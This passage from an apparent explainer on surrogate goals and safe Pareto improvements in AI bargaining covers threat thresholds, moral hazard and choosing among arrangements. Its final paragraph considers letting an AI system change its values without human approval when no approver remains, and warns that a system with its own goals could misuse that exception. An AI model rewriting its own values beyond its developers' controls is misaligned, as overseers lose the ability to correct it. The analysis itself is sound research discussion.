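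The method replaces the crash with a payment to an investor, so somebody benefits. It requires drivers who can pay and an investor who can't influence them. Two firms might manage this, but it is hard to see who would enforce the payment if the drivers were two governments on the brink of war.

### Bolder demands

If failed bargains do less harm, agents may take greater risks. In the advertising example, threatening is profitable for the rival as long as the agent refuses less than 54.5 per cent of the time. Lowering the rival's cost of carrying out the threat from $100 to $95 raises that threshold only to 55.8 per cent, so few new threats would appear. If the rival had to burn only $50, the threshold would be 70.6 per cent. A careless choice of surrogate could therefore attract many more threats, although carrying them out would do no direct harm.

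The side with the surrogate goal may also become bolder. A firm that knows its rival can only burn money has a reason to tell its agent to always refuse. The rival would then lose by threatening the surrogate and might return to advertisements. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects others to join a safe Pareto improvement only if joining doesn't lead the first agent to demand more.

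That requirement could mean that an agent must demand the same amount whether or not the other side joins. It could also mean that the agent must demand what it would have demanded if it had known the other side would not join. An agent that always demands 60 per cent, but would have demanded 50 if it had known this, meets the first version and fails the second. Researchers disagree about whether the second is necessary. If it is, developers may have to give an agent its surrogate goal before anyone decides what the agent will demand, so that whoever sets the demands has something to lose.

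An agent can also protect itself against a bolder opponent by offering the simulated fight only if that opponent asks for no more than it would have without the offer. An opponent that asked for more would again risk a real fight. To apply this rule, the agent has to verify what its opponent would have done in different circumstances, which is harder than verifying what it is doing now. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes surrogate goals could avoid this difficulty, because others might need to check only that the agent has changed its goals and fully controls the bargaining.

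### Choosing among improvements

Instead of replacing war with an outcome worth 1 to each, the two countries could have agreed that A gets the desert whenever both demand it, which is worth 2 to A and 0 to B, or that B gets it, with the payoffs swapped. Either arrangement is better for both countries than war, but A will prefer the first and B the second. If each insists on its favourite, they are back in the original game, where they fight if both demand the desert.

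Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied this problem in randomly generated games, 50,000 of each size. Allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements more common and more valuable, but tended to make it harder to choose among them, because players could disagree about who should pay. Improvements that changed only the representatives' payoffs and options tended to be easier to agree on, but were available less often.

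DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé offer a partial answer. Under certain assumptions, each agent will prefer to join an arrangement that leaves no agent worse off than if it had given in completely. The two countries would then get at least 0 instead of −3, which is most of what they could gain. But the assumptions are demanding, because the agents have to commit themselves independently, verify how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents, and believe that those who stay out won't punish those who join. Game theorists usually derive such beliefs by assuming that each side predicts the other correctly. Two new AI systems may be unable to make such predictions, for the same reasons that make commitment races dangerous.

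The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that advanced AI systems would probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without special effort. It mainly worries that people or early AI systems will accidentally rule them out. For example, if a developer forbids its AI system to change its values without human approval, the system might be unable to adopt a surrogate goal in a war that had killed everyone who could approve it. The Center proposes an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is left to ask, and considers the added risk minimal. That may be too optimistic, since a system with goals of its own could misuse any exception that lets it rewrite its values. Building in the surrogate goal from the start would make the exception unnecessary, but developers would have to choose the goal before they knew what anyone would threaten.
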